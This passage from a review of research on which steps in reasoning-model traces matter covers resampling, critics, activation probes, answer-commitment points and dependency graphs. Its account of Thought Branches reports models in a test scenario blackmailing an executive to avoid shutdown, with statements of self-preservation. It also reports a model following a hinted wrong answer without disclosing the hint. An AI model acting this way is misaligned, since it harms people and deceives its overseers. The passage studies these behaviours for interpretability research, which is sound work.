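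The paper lists five other sentences that the model wrote at this point. Two led to the right answer, and both began converting the number. One of these, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first...", means almost the same as the original, so a good filter would exclude it. The other three led to a wrong answer, even though in one of them the model wrote the first digit as 0110, including the leading zero.

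Resampling can show whether a sentence in this trace made a correct answer more likely, which markers and labels can't. Sentence 9 begins with "Wait", sentence 12 with "But wait" and sentence 13 with "Alternatively", so a program that cuts at reflection markers could start a new thought at all three. The chance of a correct answer kept falling through sentences 9 and 12, although both are labelled uncertainty management and read like the start of a correction. Sentence 12 mentions converting the number and looking for leading zeros, but most continuations from there didn't benefit from either idea.

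Bogdan and colleagues say that the model finds the reason for the conflict in sentence 66, which suggests that leading zeros don't count. But sentence 68 contains another argument for 20, and sentence 71 is a question about which answer is correct. The rollouts don't all reach 19 until after sentence 73.

### Effects on later sentences

A sentence can also influence what the model writes next without changing the answer. To measure this, Bogdan and colleagues calculated how much more often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears when an earlier sentence is kept than when a different idea replaces it. The value can be positive or negative, and a positive value means the earlier sentence makes the later one more likely.

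An incorrect trace for another problem illustrates this. The task is to find how many more fours than eights are needed to number the pages of a 488-page book, starting from 1. The model counts 187 fours and 98 eights, but it misses one four in the units place, so it gets a difference of 89 instead of 90.

In sentence 64 of this trace, the model remarks that 89 seems quite a large difference, which raises the probability of several later checks by 0.25 to 0.32. In sentence 83, it decides to check the hundreds place again, which raises the probability of the final answer statement by 0.41. These checks affect the text, but they don't find the missing 4. A sentence can therefore have a large effect by this measure without helping to correct the reasoning.

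### Looking at attention instead

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for important sentences by examining the model's attention heads. An attention head is a component that sets how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. For each head, they averaged the attention that each sentence receives from later text, excluding the sentences closest to it. They call the heads that concentrate on a few sentences "receiver heads".

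To find the receiver heads, they calculated the kurtosis of each head's scores, which is high when a few values are far above the rest. The same heads tended to stand out in different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between kurtosis in one half of the problems and in the other. Receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But the average for randomly chosen heads was not much lower, at 0.45.

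Receiver heads attended most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, and little to computation. This only partly matches the resampling results, in which self-checking mattered fairly little to the final answer. The correlation between the receiver-head attention a sentence received and its effect on later text was 0.22. It was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so the relationship is probably real, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank.

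The researchers tested the receiver heads by disabling them. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, chosen for their high kurtosis, reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%. Disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37.3%. With 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 48.8% for the high-kurtosis heads and 52.7% for the others, too close to tell apart with 32 problems. Removing receiver heads was therefore clearly more harmful only when the researchers disabled more than a quarter of the model's heads.

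In their third method, attention suppression, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed for each token of every later sentence. This is meant to isolate one sentence's direct effect on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the text in between.

The correlation between suppression and resampling was 0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these values substantial because the two methods measure partly different things and rollouts are noisy. They could check how much noise lowers the correlations by splitting the rollouts in half and correlating the scores from each half. Until then, neither attention method can replace resampling for judging whether a particular sentence matters. Suppression also creates a situation that never occurs in normal use,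 where a sentence is in the text but the model cannot attend to it.

### When a deleted idea comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea, because the model may generate it again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes some important sentences look unimportant.

For example, suppose a model reaches a decision 90% of the time with an idea and 30% of the time without it. If the idea is deleted but returns in 70% of the rollouts, the model will still reach the decision in 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72% of them. The experiment would then show a drop of only 18 points, from 90% to 72%, even though the idea makes a difference of 60 points.

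Macar and colleagues measure how stubbornly an idea returns with a score called resilience:

1. They resample the trace from the position of the sentence.
2. In the new text, they find the sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, they move to that sentence, resample from there and add one to the score.
4. They stop when no similar sentence appears or when they reach a set limit.

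They then define a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance. It uses the same KL divergence as before, but the rollouts without the sentence must also contain no similar sentence anywhere later.

Macar and colleagues applied resampling to a scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled the sentences using categories made for this scenario, such as identifying leverage, generating a plan and self-preservation.

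The categories had roughly equal importance by the original measure, but plan generation stood out by the stricter one. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter measure. They were also the least resilient and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues found no evidence that these statements drive the blackmail, although a reader would probably take them as the motive. The researchers don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation plays a role inside the models.

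The high score for planning may partly come from how the measure works. A rollout that ends in blackmail will usually contain a plan for it, so keeping only the rollouts without such a plan removes many of those that end in blackmail, regardless of the original sentence's effect. This problem is smaller for statements about survival, since a model can plan blackmail without mentioning survival.

The new ranking comes from a different task with different categories, so it doesn't replace the one from *Thought Anchors*. In the mathematics traces, planning sentences already had high importance under the original measure. Applying the stricter measure to those traces would show whether some calculations become more important when the model can't write them again.

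*Thought Branches* also tests a simpler alternative to resampling, inserting a sentence by hand. Macar and colleagues added sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts to the traces. Some were handwritten or taken from other traces, and others were ones the model itself had produced at that point. The handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on the rate of blackmail on average, while the model's own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An edit may therefore have no effect only because the inserted sentence didn't fit the text around it.

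This may depend on the task. In mathematics problems, the model ignored 9.2% of the handwritten insertions but 32.3% of its own sentences.

### What it costs

A trace of 144 sentences with 100 rollouts per sentence requires 144 × 100 = 14,400 continuations. The rollouts from just after one sentence also serve as the rollouts from just before the next, so each set needs to be sampled only once. The 20 traces in the main experiment still require about 288,000 continuations.

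A continuation from a random point in a 4,208-token trace replaces, on average, about half of the trace. If the new text is about as long as the text it replaces, resampling one trace takes roughly 30 million tokens, or 7,200 times the trace's length. Resilience scores take more tokens, because each time an idea returns, another round of resampling is needed.

The estimated change in accuracy at a sentence can have a standard error of several percentage points, and halving that error would take four times as many rollouts.

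Macar and colleagues say that the main limitation of their approach is the compute it requires, and that it is better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs. They suggest sampling more rollouts at some positions than at others. In their study of how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, they addressed the limitation differently, by generating 500 traces for each version of a résumé, sampling only one continuation from each sentence, and grouping similar sentences from different traces.

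This takes about as much compute as resampling five traces of the same length 100 times per sentence. It can show whether a kind of remark tends to help or hurt an applicant. For example, saying that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a "yes" by up to 7.5 percentage points. But it can't score a single sentence in a single trace, which a training signal for individual steps would need.

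### What the rankings leave open

The evidence on mathematics comes from ten problems that one model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The Llama replication used the same problems, and that model was also trained on R1's outputs, so the two models may share behaviors that other reasoning models lack.

The ranking of sentence types is also weaker evidence than the score of a single sentence. Resampling changes one sentence and holds the earlier text constant, but it doesn't control where in a trace each type of sentence appears. An early sentence usually has more influence because less of the answer is settled. In the *Thought Anchors* data, problem setup comes early and has fairly high importance, self-checking comes later and scores lower, and final answer statements come last and score lowest. Comparing plans and calculations at similar points in the traces would show how much of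 the difference between them is due to position.

A sentence's position affects its attention score in two opposite ways. Later sentences compete with more earlier text for attention, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer on average to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects invalidate their results, but they corrected for position only by ignoring nearby sentences.

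Resampling can also understate the importance of redundant sentences. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, sentence 8 reaches the answer 40 by correcting the first attempt, and sentence 9 reaches it by a different method. If either sentence is enough for the model to finish correctly, replacing only one will not change the final answer. Both could then receive a score near zero, even if the model would fail with both missing.

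Small influences from many sentences can also add up. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 traces in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of each trace and let the model continue from there. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model chose the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Scoring these sentences one at a time could make each look unimportant, although together they changed the answer.

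## Predicting a step's importance from its text or from activations

Having a person or a model read a trace and pick out the steps that matter would take much less compute than resampling it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du and colleagues tested whether language models can do this, and most did poorly.

One of their traces, for a competition geometry problem, shows why a step's importance is hard to predict from its text. In step 220, the model writes "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." In step 305, it writes "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." Step 220 left the probability of the model's final answer unchanged, while step 305 uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%. Because a specific suspicion can also be wrong, a reader could not be sure that step 305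 mattered more just because it is more specific.

### Importance as advantage

Du and colleagues define a step's importance as its advantage, which is the change it makes to the value. Their main version, self-advantage, counts a rollout as a success if it reaches the same answer as the original trace, right or wrong. The other version counts a rollout as a success only if it reaches the correct answer. The two versions are identical when the original trace reaches the correct answer.

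They collected ten responses to each of 180 mathematics problems from three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They cut the responses at blank lines and drew 50 rollouts at each step. To save compute, they mostly ran the models with thinking mode off, which gives responses of dozens of steps, sometimes over 100. They also ran the smallest model with thinking mode on for three of the six benchmarks, excluding traces longer than 600 steps. Most of their results therefore come from responses much shorter than a typical reasoning trace.

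They call a step consequential if it changes the value by more than 0.1 in either direction.

### Why one step can't be tested alone

An advantage is the difference between two estimates, and both are noisy. If the value is near 0.5 and each estimate uses 50 rollouts, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.1

The noise is then as large as the effect researchers want to find. Du and colleagues calculate that a test comparing only the rollouts before and after one step can reliably detect a change of about 0.28 or more. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at each point. They note that MathShepherd, which labels steps automatically, used only 8, giving a standard error of 0.25.

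They therefore look for changes that last. If a step really raises the value from 0.5 to 0.6, the value should stay near 0.6 until something else changes it, so rollouts from the following steps also count as evidence. Their method has three stages:

1. A program divides the series of values into flat stretches separated by jumps. It pays a penalty for every jump, set so that at most 2% of simulated flat series receive one by mistake.
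2. It pools the rollouts within each stretch. A stretch of 25 steps has 1,250 rollouts, so the standard error of the difference between two such stretches is only 0.02.
3. It keeps a jump if the probability that it exceeds 0.1 is at least 95% and if it can pin the jump to a single step.

For self-advantage, the program found 17,310 jumps and kept 7,563. To check the method, the researchers selected steps using half of the rollouts and tested them on the other half. Between 97% and 99% of the selected steps passed again, compared with 10% to 36% of those chosen by testing each step separately.

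The method is less suited to gradual change. In simulations where a value rose steadily over five steps, it attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time. Most of the steps it selects are real, but it misses many smaller ones, including about half of the lasting jumps of 0.15.

### How the value changes during a response

Consequential steps are rare. They make up 1.8% of steps in the main test set for Qwen3-1.7B without thinking, and about 0.5% with thinking on.

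In the non-thinking model's correct responses, expressions of doubt and self-checks are the most likely to be consequential. With thinking on, calculations and expressions of doubt are the most likely. In wrong responses, it is the statement of the final answer, which suggests that the model often settles on a wrong answer only at the end. Bogdan and colleagues, by contrast, found that calculations had low counterfactual importance. The two studies used different models, units and measures, so the disagreement could have several causes.

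Du and colleagues also found that the share of responses in which a correct answer was likely from the first step onwards rose from 24% without thinking to 61% with it. They conclude that thinking helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before the response begins. But these likelihoods come from rollouts in which the model goes on to reason at full length. A high likelihood at the first step therefore shows that the model will usually reach the answer, not that it already has it. Forcing the model to answer at that point would help separate these two possibilities.

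In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly. When the researchers added a remark that an expert thought the post's author was not in the wrong, the share of responses agreeing with the expert rose from 37% to 95%, and the share with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The responses were only slightly shorter, averaging 16.4 steps instead of 18.9. A reader would still see the model weighing the arguments, although its answer was nearly certain from the start.

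### Judges and critics

To test whether a step's importance can be predicted from its text, Du and colleagues gave four Qwen models the problem, the reference answer, the full response and one step. They prompted each model, without further training, to act as a judge and rate the step's advantage from −1 to 1. They also trained each model as a critic, using rollout results, to predict the value after each step, and calculated the advantage from the difference between neighbouring predictions.

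They ranked the steps by predicted importance and gave each ranking a precision–recall score, which averages precision (the share of selected steps that are consequential) over different levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02 because so few steps are consequential.

Even a perfect reader couldn't score 1, because the labels come from noisy rollouts. The researchers estimated a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, of about 0.6 by using half of the rollouts to predict the labels obtained from the other half.

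The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about nine times below the ceiling. Judges asked to estimate values rather than advantages did no better than chance at any size. Training helped, but much more for wrong responses than for correct ones:

| | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |

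The same gap appears in the critics' most confident choices. Among the top 0.5% of steps in wrong responses, 55% to 60% were consequential, close to the ceiling of 61% to 62%. In correct responses, only 8% to 16% were consequential, far below the ceiling of 72%.

Du and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may be spurious, because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to recognise. Their results for the other version of advantage, which counts only correct answers as successes, support this. With that version, the critics do at least as well on correct responses as on wrong ones, relative to chance. The definition of importance stays the same for correct responses, but in wrong ones the critics now have to find the steps that changed the chance of a right answer, instead of those that led to the model's wrong answer. They are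 much worse at finding these steps, although someone trying to correct the reasoning would need to know which they are.

The researchers conclude that importance can be only partly predicted from the text. In principle, though, the text and the model that wrote it determine every value, because each rollout starts from only those two things. A critic has to learn how that model tends to continue a text. The critics were trained on responses to at most 150 problems, so more training data might improve them. A larger critic probably wouldn't help much, since the 1.7-billion-parameter critic scored about as well as the 27-billion-parameter one on self-advantage.

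### A necessary step can have no advantage

Two invented examples show why Du and colleagues prefer advantage to KL divergence, which Bogdan and colleagues used to measure shifts in the answers.

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 50% both before and after a step, while two wrong answers swap probabilities of 45% and 5%. The KL divergence is 0.88, but the advantage is zero. Another step raises the right answer from 50% to 80% and lowers the only wrong answer from 50% to 20%. Its KL divergence is 0.22, and its advantage is +0.30. Advantage is the better measure for rewarding progress towards the right answer. KL divergence is more useful for finding every step that changes the model's answers, including steps that replace one common mistake with another.

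Advantage can be zero even for a step that matters. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a model working out whether a logical expression is true. One step evaluates a part of the expression that the answer depends on, and the model might have gone wrong if it had written something else there. But a capable model reaches the right answer from any point in the trace, so the value is already 1 before the step, and the advantage is zero.

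They don't regard this as a flaw, because the step tells us nothing new about where the model will end up. They also derive how advantage relates to a comparison with only the other steps the model could have written. Let p be the probability that the model writes step a after text s:

Advantage over the alternatives = A(s, a) / (1 − p)

Suppose the model writes the step 90% of the time and then succeeds in 98% of rollouts, compared with 48% after any other step. The value before the step is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.93, so the advantage is only 0.05. Dividing by 0.1, the probability of writing a different step, gives 0.50, which is the difference between 98% and 48%. A step can therefore matter a lot but have a small advantage because the model almost always writes it.

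The researchers did not try to measure this second quantity, since that requires deciding when two differently worded steps count as the same.

### Reading importance from activations

Another approach is to predict whether a sentence is important from a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token as the model processes the trace. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, trained small classifiers called probes to do this.

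They define a sentence's importance by whether it can be removed rather than by its advantage. Using five open reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems, they kept only traces that reached the correct answer on problems the model couldn't usually solve without reasoning. They deleted sentences that gave the answer away and cut each trace off at the point where the model could first answer reliably. A program then removed more sentences as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text stayed reasonably probable under the model.

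The sentences left at the end form the core of the trace. The program tried removing sentences in three different orders:

| How the program chose what to remove | Average size of the core |
|---|---|
| Influence measured inside the model | 18–31% of sentences |
| Random order | 22–33% |
| Ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the text | 31–43% |

Nikankin and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's internals reveal a step's importance better than its text does. The internal measure beat the random order in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but only by about two to four percentage points. Most of the reduction seems to come from testing removals repeatedly, which works almost as well without a ranking. Using Gemini's ranking gave worse results than using no ranking.

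For the probes, a sentence counted as important if it was in the core and as removable if the program had discarded it early for having little influence. Nearly half of the sentences fell in between and were left out. With equal numbers of both kinds, the probes were right 80% to 84% of the time. Probes given each sentence without the text before it scored 57% to 76%, and Gemini, given the full trace, scored 60% or less.

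The test could have been circular, because the researchers had used the model's internals to produce the labels. That is unlikely, since they got 75% to 83% when they repeated it with labels from the random order. But they split the labelled data into training and test sets by sentence rather than by problem. The share of removable sentences varies widely from trace to trace, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognising which trace a sentence came from. Splitting by problem would rule this out.

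Activations at a given sentence depend only on that sentence and the text before it. A probe could therefore flag a sentence as important as soon as the model has written it, before any later step uses it.

The probes don't need the activations of the model that wrote the trace. When Nikankin and colleagues had a second model read the trace and trained a probe on its activations, the probe predicted the labels about as well. The second model had received only the text, so the text must contain much of the information. Gemini's low score shows that a judge not trained on the labels couldn't extract it. ModernBERT, a text model trained on the same labels, is a fairer comparison. It also did worse than the probes, but it is much smaller than most of the reasoning models.

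The critics in the study by Du and colleagues also predict from a language model's internal state after it reads the text, so the two studies differ more in the prediction task than in the input. In one, the predictor has to separate the most removable steps from the least removable in a balanced set, while in the other it has to find the rare steps that change the value. If only 1.8% of steps were important, a probe that correctly classified 80% of important steps and 80% of unimportant ones would be right about only 7% of the steps it flagged as important.

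Nikankin and colleagues also report several negative results:

- They changed single sentences by deleting them, replacing them with filler, paraphrasing them, or substituting activations averaged over other contexts. In most cases, none of these changes had a meaningful effect on the answer.
- They found no set of functional roles that explained which sentences were in the core.
- When they translated the probes' weights into words, the words made no sense.
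- They mapped one model's activations onto another's and applied the second model's probe. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 70%, so either the models represent importance differently or the mapping lost the relevant information.

If removing one sentence rarely changes the answer, as in the first result, a sentence's importance label depends on which others the program has already removed. When two sentences supply the same fact, the program can remove whichever it tries first but must then keep the other.

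### The sentence where the answer settles

Some uses require only the point at which the answer stops changing, not a score for every step. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) look for this point by stopping a model after each sentence and forcing it to answer. They record the answer and the probability the model gives to the answer's first token. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise in this probability.

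They tested three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the change usually happened in one sentence. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the tokens, compared with 43% to 68% for gpt-oss.

Scalena and colleagues used only traces in which the model failed without reasoning and reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5, which makes a large jump in confidence more likely. The definition also gives every trace a boundary, even if confidence rises gradually.

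Forced answers can also change long after the answers from rollouts do. In the trace about the base-16 number 66666, the commitment boundary would probably fall near the end of the conversion to decimal, so it would not mark the plan that led to the conversion.

The researchers call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the final answer. To test this, they changed numbers in gpt-oss traces for AIME 2025 problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed 50%, the model kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

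The design of this comparison favours their conclusion, because the model saw only the altered text up to the boundary in the first condition, but saw the intact reasoning as well as the altered ending in the second. Leaving the ending intact in the first condition would show whether the model can use it to recover. Heavy changes to the later text altered the answer in 28% of runs, so that text isn't irrelevant. Scalena and colleagues also warn against concluding that it is useless, because it may serve purposes that a forced answer doesn't measure.

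Words such as "wait" and "but" were about equally common on both sides of the boundary, so they don't show whether the answer is still open.

### Stopping at the boundary

Forcing an answer after every sentence is too slow for everyday use, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise from the activations whether the model has no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. They trained the probes on MATH500 and also tested them on the other three benchmarks. Their main stopping rule ends the trace once the probe classifies two consecutive sentences as having a final answer.

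The abstract reports shortening traces by up to 55% with negligible impact on performance. One source of this figure is Gemma on MATH500, where the probe fired too early in 16% of traces and never fired in 25%. The conclusion gives a lower maximum of 35%, with minimal loss of accuracy.

The trade-off is clearer for gpt-oss. On MATH500, stopping at the first positive prediction saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the original accuracy, a loss of about nine percentage points. Waiting for five positive predictions in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while saving only 6% of the tokens. The probes still did better than cutting every trace after a fixed percentage of its length, so they detect differences between traces.

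Belkhiter and colleagues try to stop traces using only the text. Their method, TRACES, uses a small classifier to label each step with one of their 13 categories as the model writes it. In traces that ended correctly, restatements of the problem and recalled definitions were common before the model could first give the right answer. Verification and final conclusions became common afterwards. TRACES calls the first pair constructive and the second pair evaluative, and keeps a running ratio:

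R = constructive steps so far / (constructive + evaluative steps so far)

The trace stops once R has fallen far enough. Belkhiter and colleagues report 20% to 50% fewer tokens at comparable accuracy on five benchmarks. On harder benchmarks, including a set of olympiad problems, they had to stop later to preserve accuracy. They applied the rule to completed traces, so the savings were not measured in live use.

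The invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5 shows how the rule can fail. Sentence 1 restates the problem, so R starts at 1. Sentence 6 states a conclusion, the wrong answer 46, and R falls to 1/2. Sentence 7 begins a check, and R falls to 1/3. A rule that stopped at 1/2 would return 46 just before the check that reveals the mistake. The labels show that the model has started to conclude and check, but not whether its conclusion is right.

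R will also tend to fall in any long trace, because models usually restate the problem near the start. Some of the savings may therefore come from stopping late in the trace rather than from detecting that the model has found the answer. Belkhiter and colleagues compare TRACES with an ideal stopping point and with prompts that ask for less text. Comparing TRACES with cuts at fixed lengths, as Scalena and colleagues did with their probes, would show how much the labels contribute.

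### What a grader can judge from the text

A grader that sees only text can check whether a step is correct. For example, it can verify that 6 × 65,536 = 393,216 without knowing what else the model might have written. But the step's effect on the chance of a right answer depends on those alternatives, which the trace doesn't show. So judges and critics may be able to detect errors despite their low scores on importance.

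The results are evidence against asking an untrained judge to pick out the steps that deserve credit for an answer. People may have the same difficulty, but Du and colleagues tested only language models. The task of process reward models trained on rollout labels is closer to that of the critics, because they also have to predict how a particular model will continue.

Checking whether a sentence is correct also isn't enough to determine its importance. In the invented trace, a grader could mark sentence 6 as false and sentences 3 and 10 as true. Sentence 3 gives the number of multiples of 3, which the answer depends on, while sentence 10 only repeats a result that the model has already reached twice. If the model nearly always counts the multiples of 3 correctly, both sentences would also have an advantage close to zero.

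## Trees and graphs built from steps

The order of the units in a trace often differs from how they depend on one another. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, sentence 9 starts again from the counts in sentences 3 to 5 and doesn't use sentences 6 to 8. Sentence 10 compares the results of sentences 8 and 9. Some researchers therefore link each unit to the earlier ones it builds on. In a tree, each unit is linked to a single earlier one, so a tree can show where the reasoning returns to an earlier point and starts again from there. A graph can also show a unit that combines several earlier ones, as sentence 10 does.

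### A tree built on a sketch of the solution

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, present LCoT2Tree, which uses DeepSeek-V3 to turn a finished trace into a tree:

1. The model writes a numbered sketch of the key steps in the solution, leaving out mistakes, checks and repetitions.
2. A program cuts the trace into thoughts at markers such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
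3. The model matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch.
4. The model compares each thought with the one before it and labels it as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification.
5. A program places the thoughts in the tree. A thought that belongs to a later step than the previous thought becomes its child. Otherwise, the program goes back to the latest node one level above the thought's step and starts a new branch there.

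Suppose the sketch of the invented trace has two steps, counting the multiples and combining the counts. Sentences 1–6 cover both steps, while sentences 7–8 and 9–10 belong only to the second. The tree has one node for the counting and three branches below it, one for each attempt to combine the counts. The tree can't show that sentence 10 draws on two of these branches.

To test whether the trees contain useful information, Jiang and colleagues trained a graph neural network, a model that takes nodes and links as input, to predict whether a trace ends in a correct answer. They used equal numbers of correct and incorrect traces, so guessing would be right half the time. For five reasoning models, the average accuracy ranged from 71% to 77%, compared with 67% to 72% for a logistic regression that used only trace length. The gain was 7 to 15 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions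 from many subjects, but less than two points on programming problems.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the trees. The network also received the running token count at each node, which gave it length as well as structure, and it could fit more complicated patterns than the regression could. It may also have learned to recognise individual problems from the shape of their trees and predict the outcome from how often the model solved each problem in the training data. The programming benchmark had only 167 problems, with about 16 responses to each, and the paper describes dividing the responses, not the problems, into training and test sets. Trees differ enough by type of problem that the same method could tell mathematics traces from science traces 84% of the time.

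Jiang and colleagues also looked for the parts of each tree that most influenced the network's predictions. In wrong responses, they often found many branches from one node, but also long jumps with little branching. They acknowledge that a trace can have a sound structure and still fail because the model misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake.

### Labelled relations between clauses

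ReasoningFlow uses much smaller units, mostly sentences and clauses, joined by links that always run from earlier units to later ones. Lee and colleagues give each unit one of eight labels, such as planning, reasoning, assumption or reflection, and each link one of 14 link labels. For example, "infer" connects a premise to its result, "execute" connects a plan to the step that carries it out, and "attack" connects a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. In the invented trace, an "attack" link runs from sentence 6 to sentence 7, and sentence 9 supports sentence 8 by reaching the same result independently.

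The earlier alpha of 0.92 for agreement on links applies only to the traces that people annotated, while the main findings come from the 1,260 traces that language models annotated. For each unit, Gemini-3-Pro listed the earlier units that the unit depends on. Its links had an F1 score of 0.646 on the human-annotated traces. Alpha and F1 should be roughly comparable here because nearly all pairs of units have no link, so the model was much less reliable than the people. F1 was 0.869 when the researchers corrected 30 automatic annotations by hand, but people editing existing links may leave doubtful ones in place.

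Counting the links shows checking in more detail than sentence labels do. Reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a complete answer about 6 times. When they explicitly corrected a step, the share of valid statements rose from 64% before the correction to 84% after it. On mathematics and science problems, 78% of the steps that the model commented on positively were correct, compared with 46% of those it commented on negatively. Gemini-3-Flash judged the correctness of the steps, so these figures also depend on its judgments.

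Lee and colleagues report that 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no chain of links to a final answer, while 6.0% led to a correct answer and 14.4% to a wrong one. This would explain why finding an error in a long trace does little to predict its outcome. But an error can also look unused because the annotator missed a link. If the annotator found each link 80% of the time, it would find all the links in a chain of five only 33% of the time.

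The links record how statements relate in meaning, not how they influence the model, so an unused error can also affect what the model writes next. When Lee and colleagues tried to predict the links from attention-suppression scores, they did little better than by linking each unit to its nearest neighbours.

### Typed dependencies and merged repetitions

CoT2Graph, the system of Banfi and colleagues, takes the units from its marker-based parser and links them as follows:

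1. For every pair of units, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads the problem and both units and chooses a relation: inference, background information, observation, meta-reflection (planning or checking), repetition or none. It also rates the strength of the relation from 0 to 10.
2. A program merges units that repeat one another. If B repeats A and C repeats B, all three become one node.
3. The merged node keeps the links of all its members. If several links connect the same two nodes in the same direction, only the strongest stays.

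Merging repeated units can create loops, which show where the model returned to earlier content. It also makes the graph sensitive to mistakes, because wrongly marking one unit as a repeat of another can join two unrelated groups of units.

Two people, one of them an author, and a language model labelled 95 pairs. The majority label matched Llama's in 85.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.82. The sample included similar numbers of pairs for each of Llama's labels except repetition, which had only one, so the check provides almost no evidence about the merging. Of the 19 pairs that Llama had labelled as unrelated, the majority found a relation in three. An average trace from the 7-billion-parameter model has 62 units and therefore 1,891 pairs. If most of them are labelled as unrelated, a similar error rate would leave out many links.

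Banfi and colleagues then trained a graph neural network to predict whether the answer was correct. It received the positions of the nodes and the pattern, types and strengths of the links, but none of the text. The table gives its accuracy on GPQA, in percent.

| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
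| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |

The order is the same for all three models, which is some evidence that the graphs add information. But the gains over LCoT2Tree are only about two points, and for the first model, the standard deviation across test sets was 2.3 points for CoT2Graph and 2.8 for LCoT2Tree. A simpler network reached 68.4% by averaging the features of all nodes and links, ignoring which nodes were connected. This suggests that the detailed pattern of connections contributes about two points at most.

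Other variants show how noisy such differences are. Hiding only the inference type lowered accuracy to 63.0%, while hiding all the types lowered it only to 66.1%. Adding information about the meaning of each step lowered accuracy to 64.8% when it should have helped, probably because the network had fewer than 450 traces to learn from.

Accuracy can also be misleadingly high if one outcome is much more common than the other. For this reason, Banfi and colleagues use macro F1 when they test whether a network trained on one model's traces works on another's. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect traces, and random guessing would score about 50% or a little less. When the training and test traces came from the same model, CoT2Graph scored 62.0% for the 7B DeepSeek model, 58.2% for the 14B model and 51.5% for MiMo. Much of the 64.8% accuracy for MiMo may therefore come from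 predicting the more common outcome.

### What the links reveal about a single step

A second network used the same kind of graph to classify individual steps, with labels from GPT-5 Mini as the standard. It correctly identified 65.2% of the relevant steps and 66.5% of the redundant ones, where guessing between the two would give 50%. It identified only 7.9% of the steps that contained an error, which the paper calls hallucinated, and 7.0% of the partially hallucinated ones.

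Banfi and colleagues conclude that redundancy is a relation between steps, while a hallucination lies inside a step. The invented trace supports this, because sentence 6 would still depend on the counts in sentences 3 to 5 if it had used the right formula, so its incoming links would look the same. But the figures of 7% and 8% exaggerate the failure. They are far below chance, as one would expect if the network labelled nearly every step correct because errors were rare. A network trained to flag more steps would find more errors but also raise more false alarms.

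The researchers also use the graphs to measure inefficiency. They compare each trace with an approximately shortest path that respects the dependencies, and attribute 49.0% of the steps to path inefficiency, which they describe as removable or poorly ordered steps. But their published algorithm deletes the steps that GPT-5 Mini labelled redundant or irrelevant and then visits every remaining node once, so the length of the path is the number of nodes left, whatever their order or dependencies. The 49.0% therefore measures how much GPT-5 Mini labelled unnecessary after the repetitions were merged.

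### The share of failed steps

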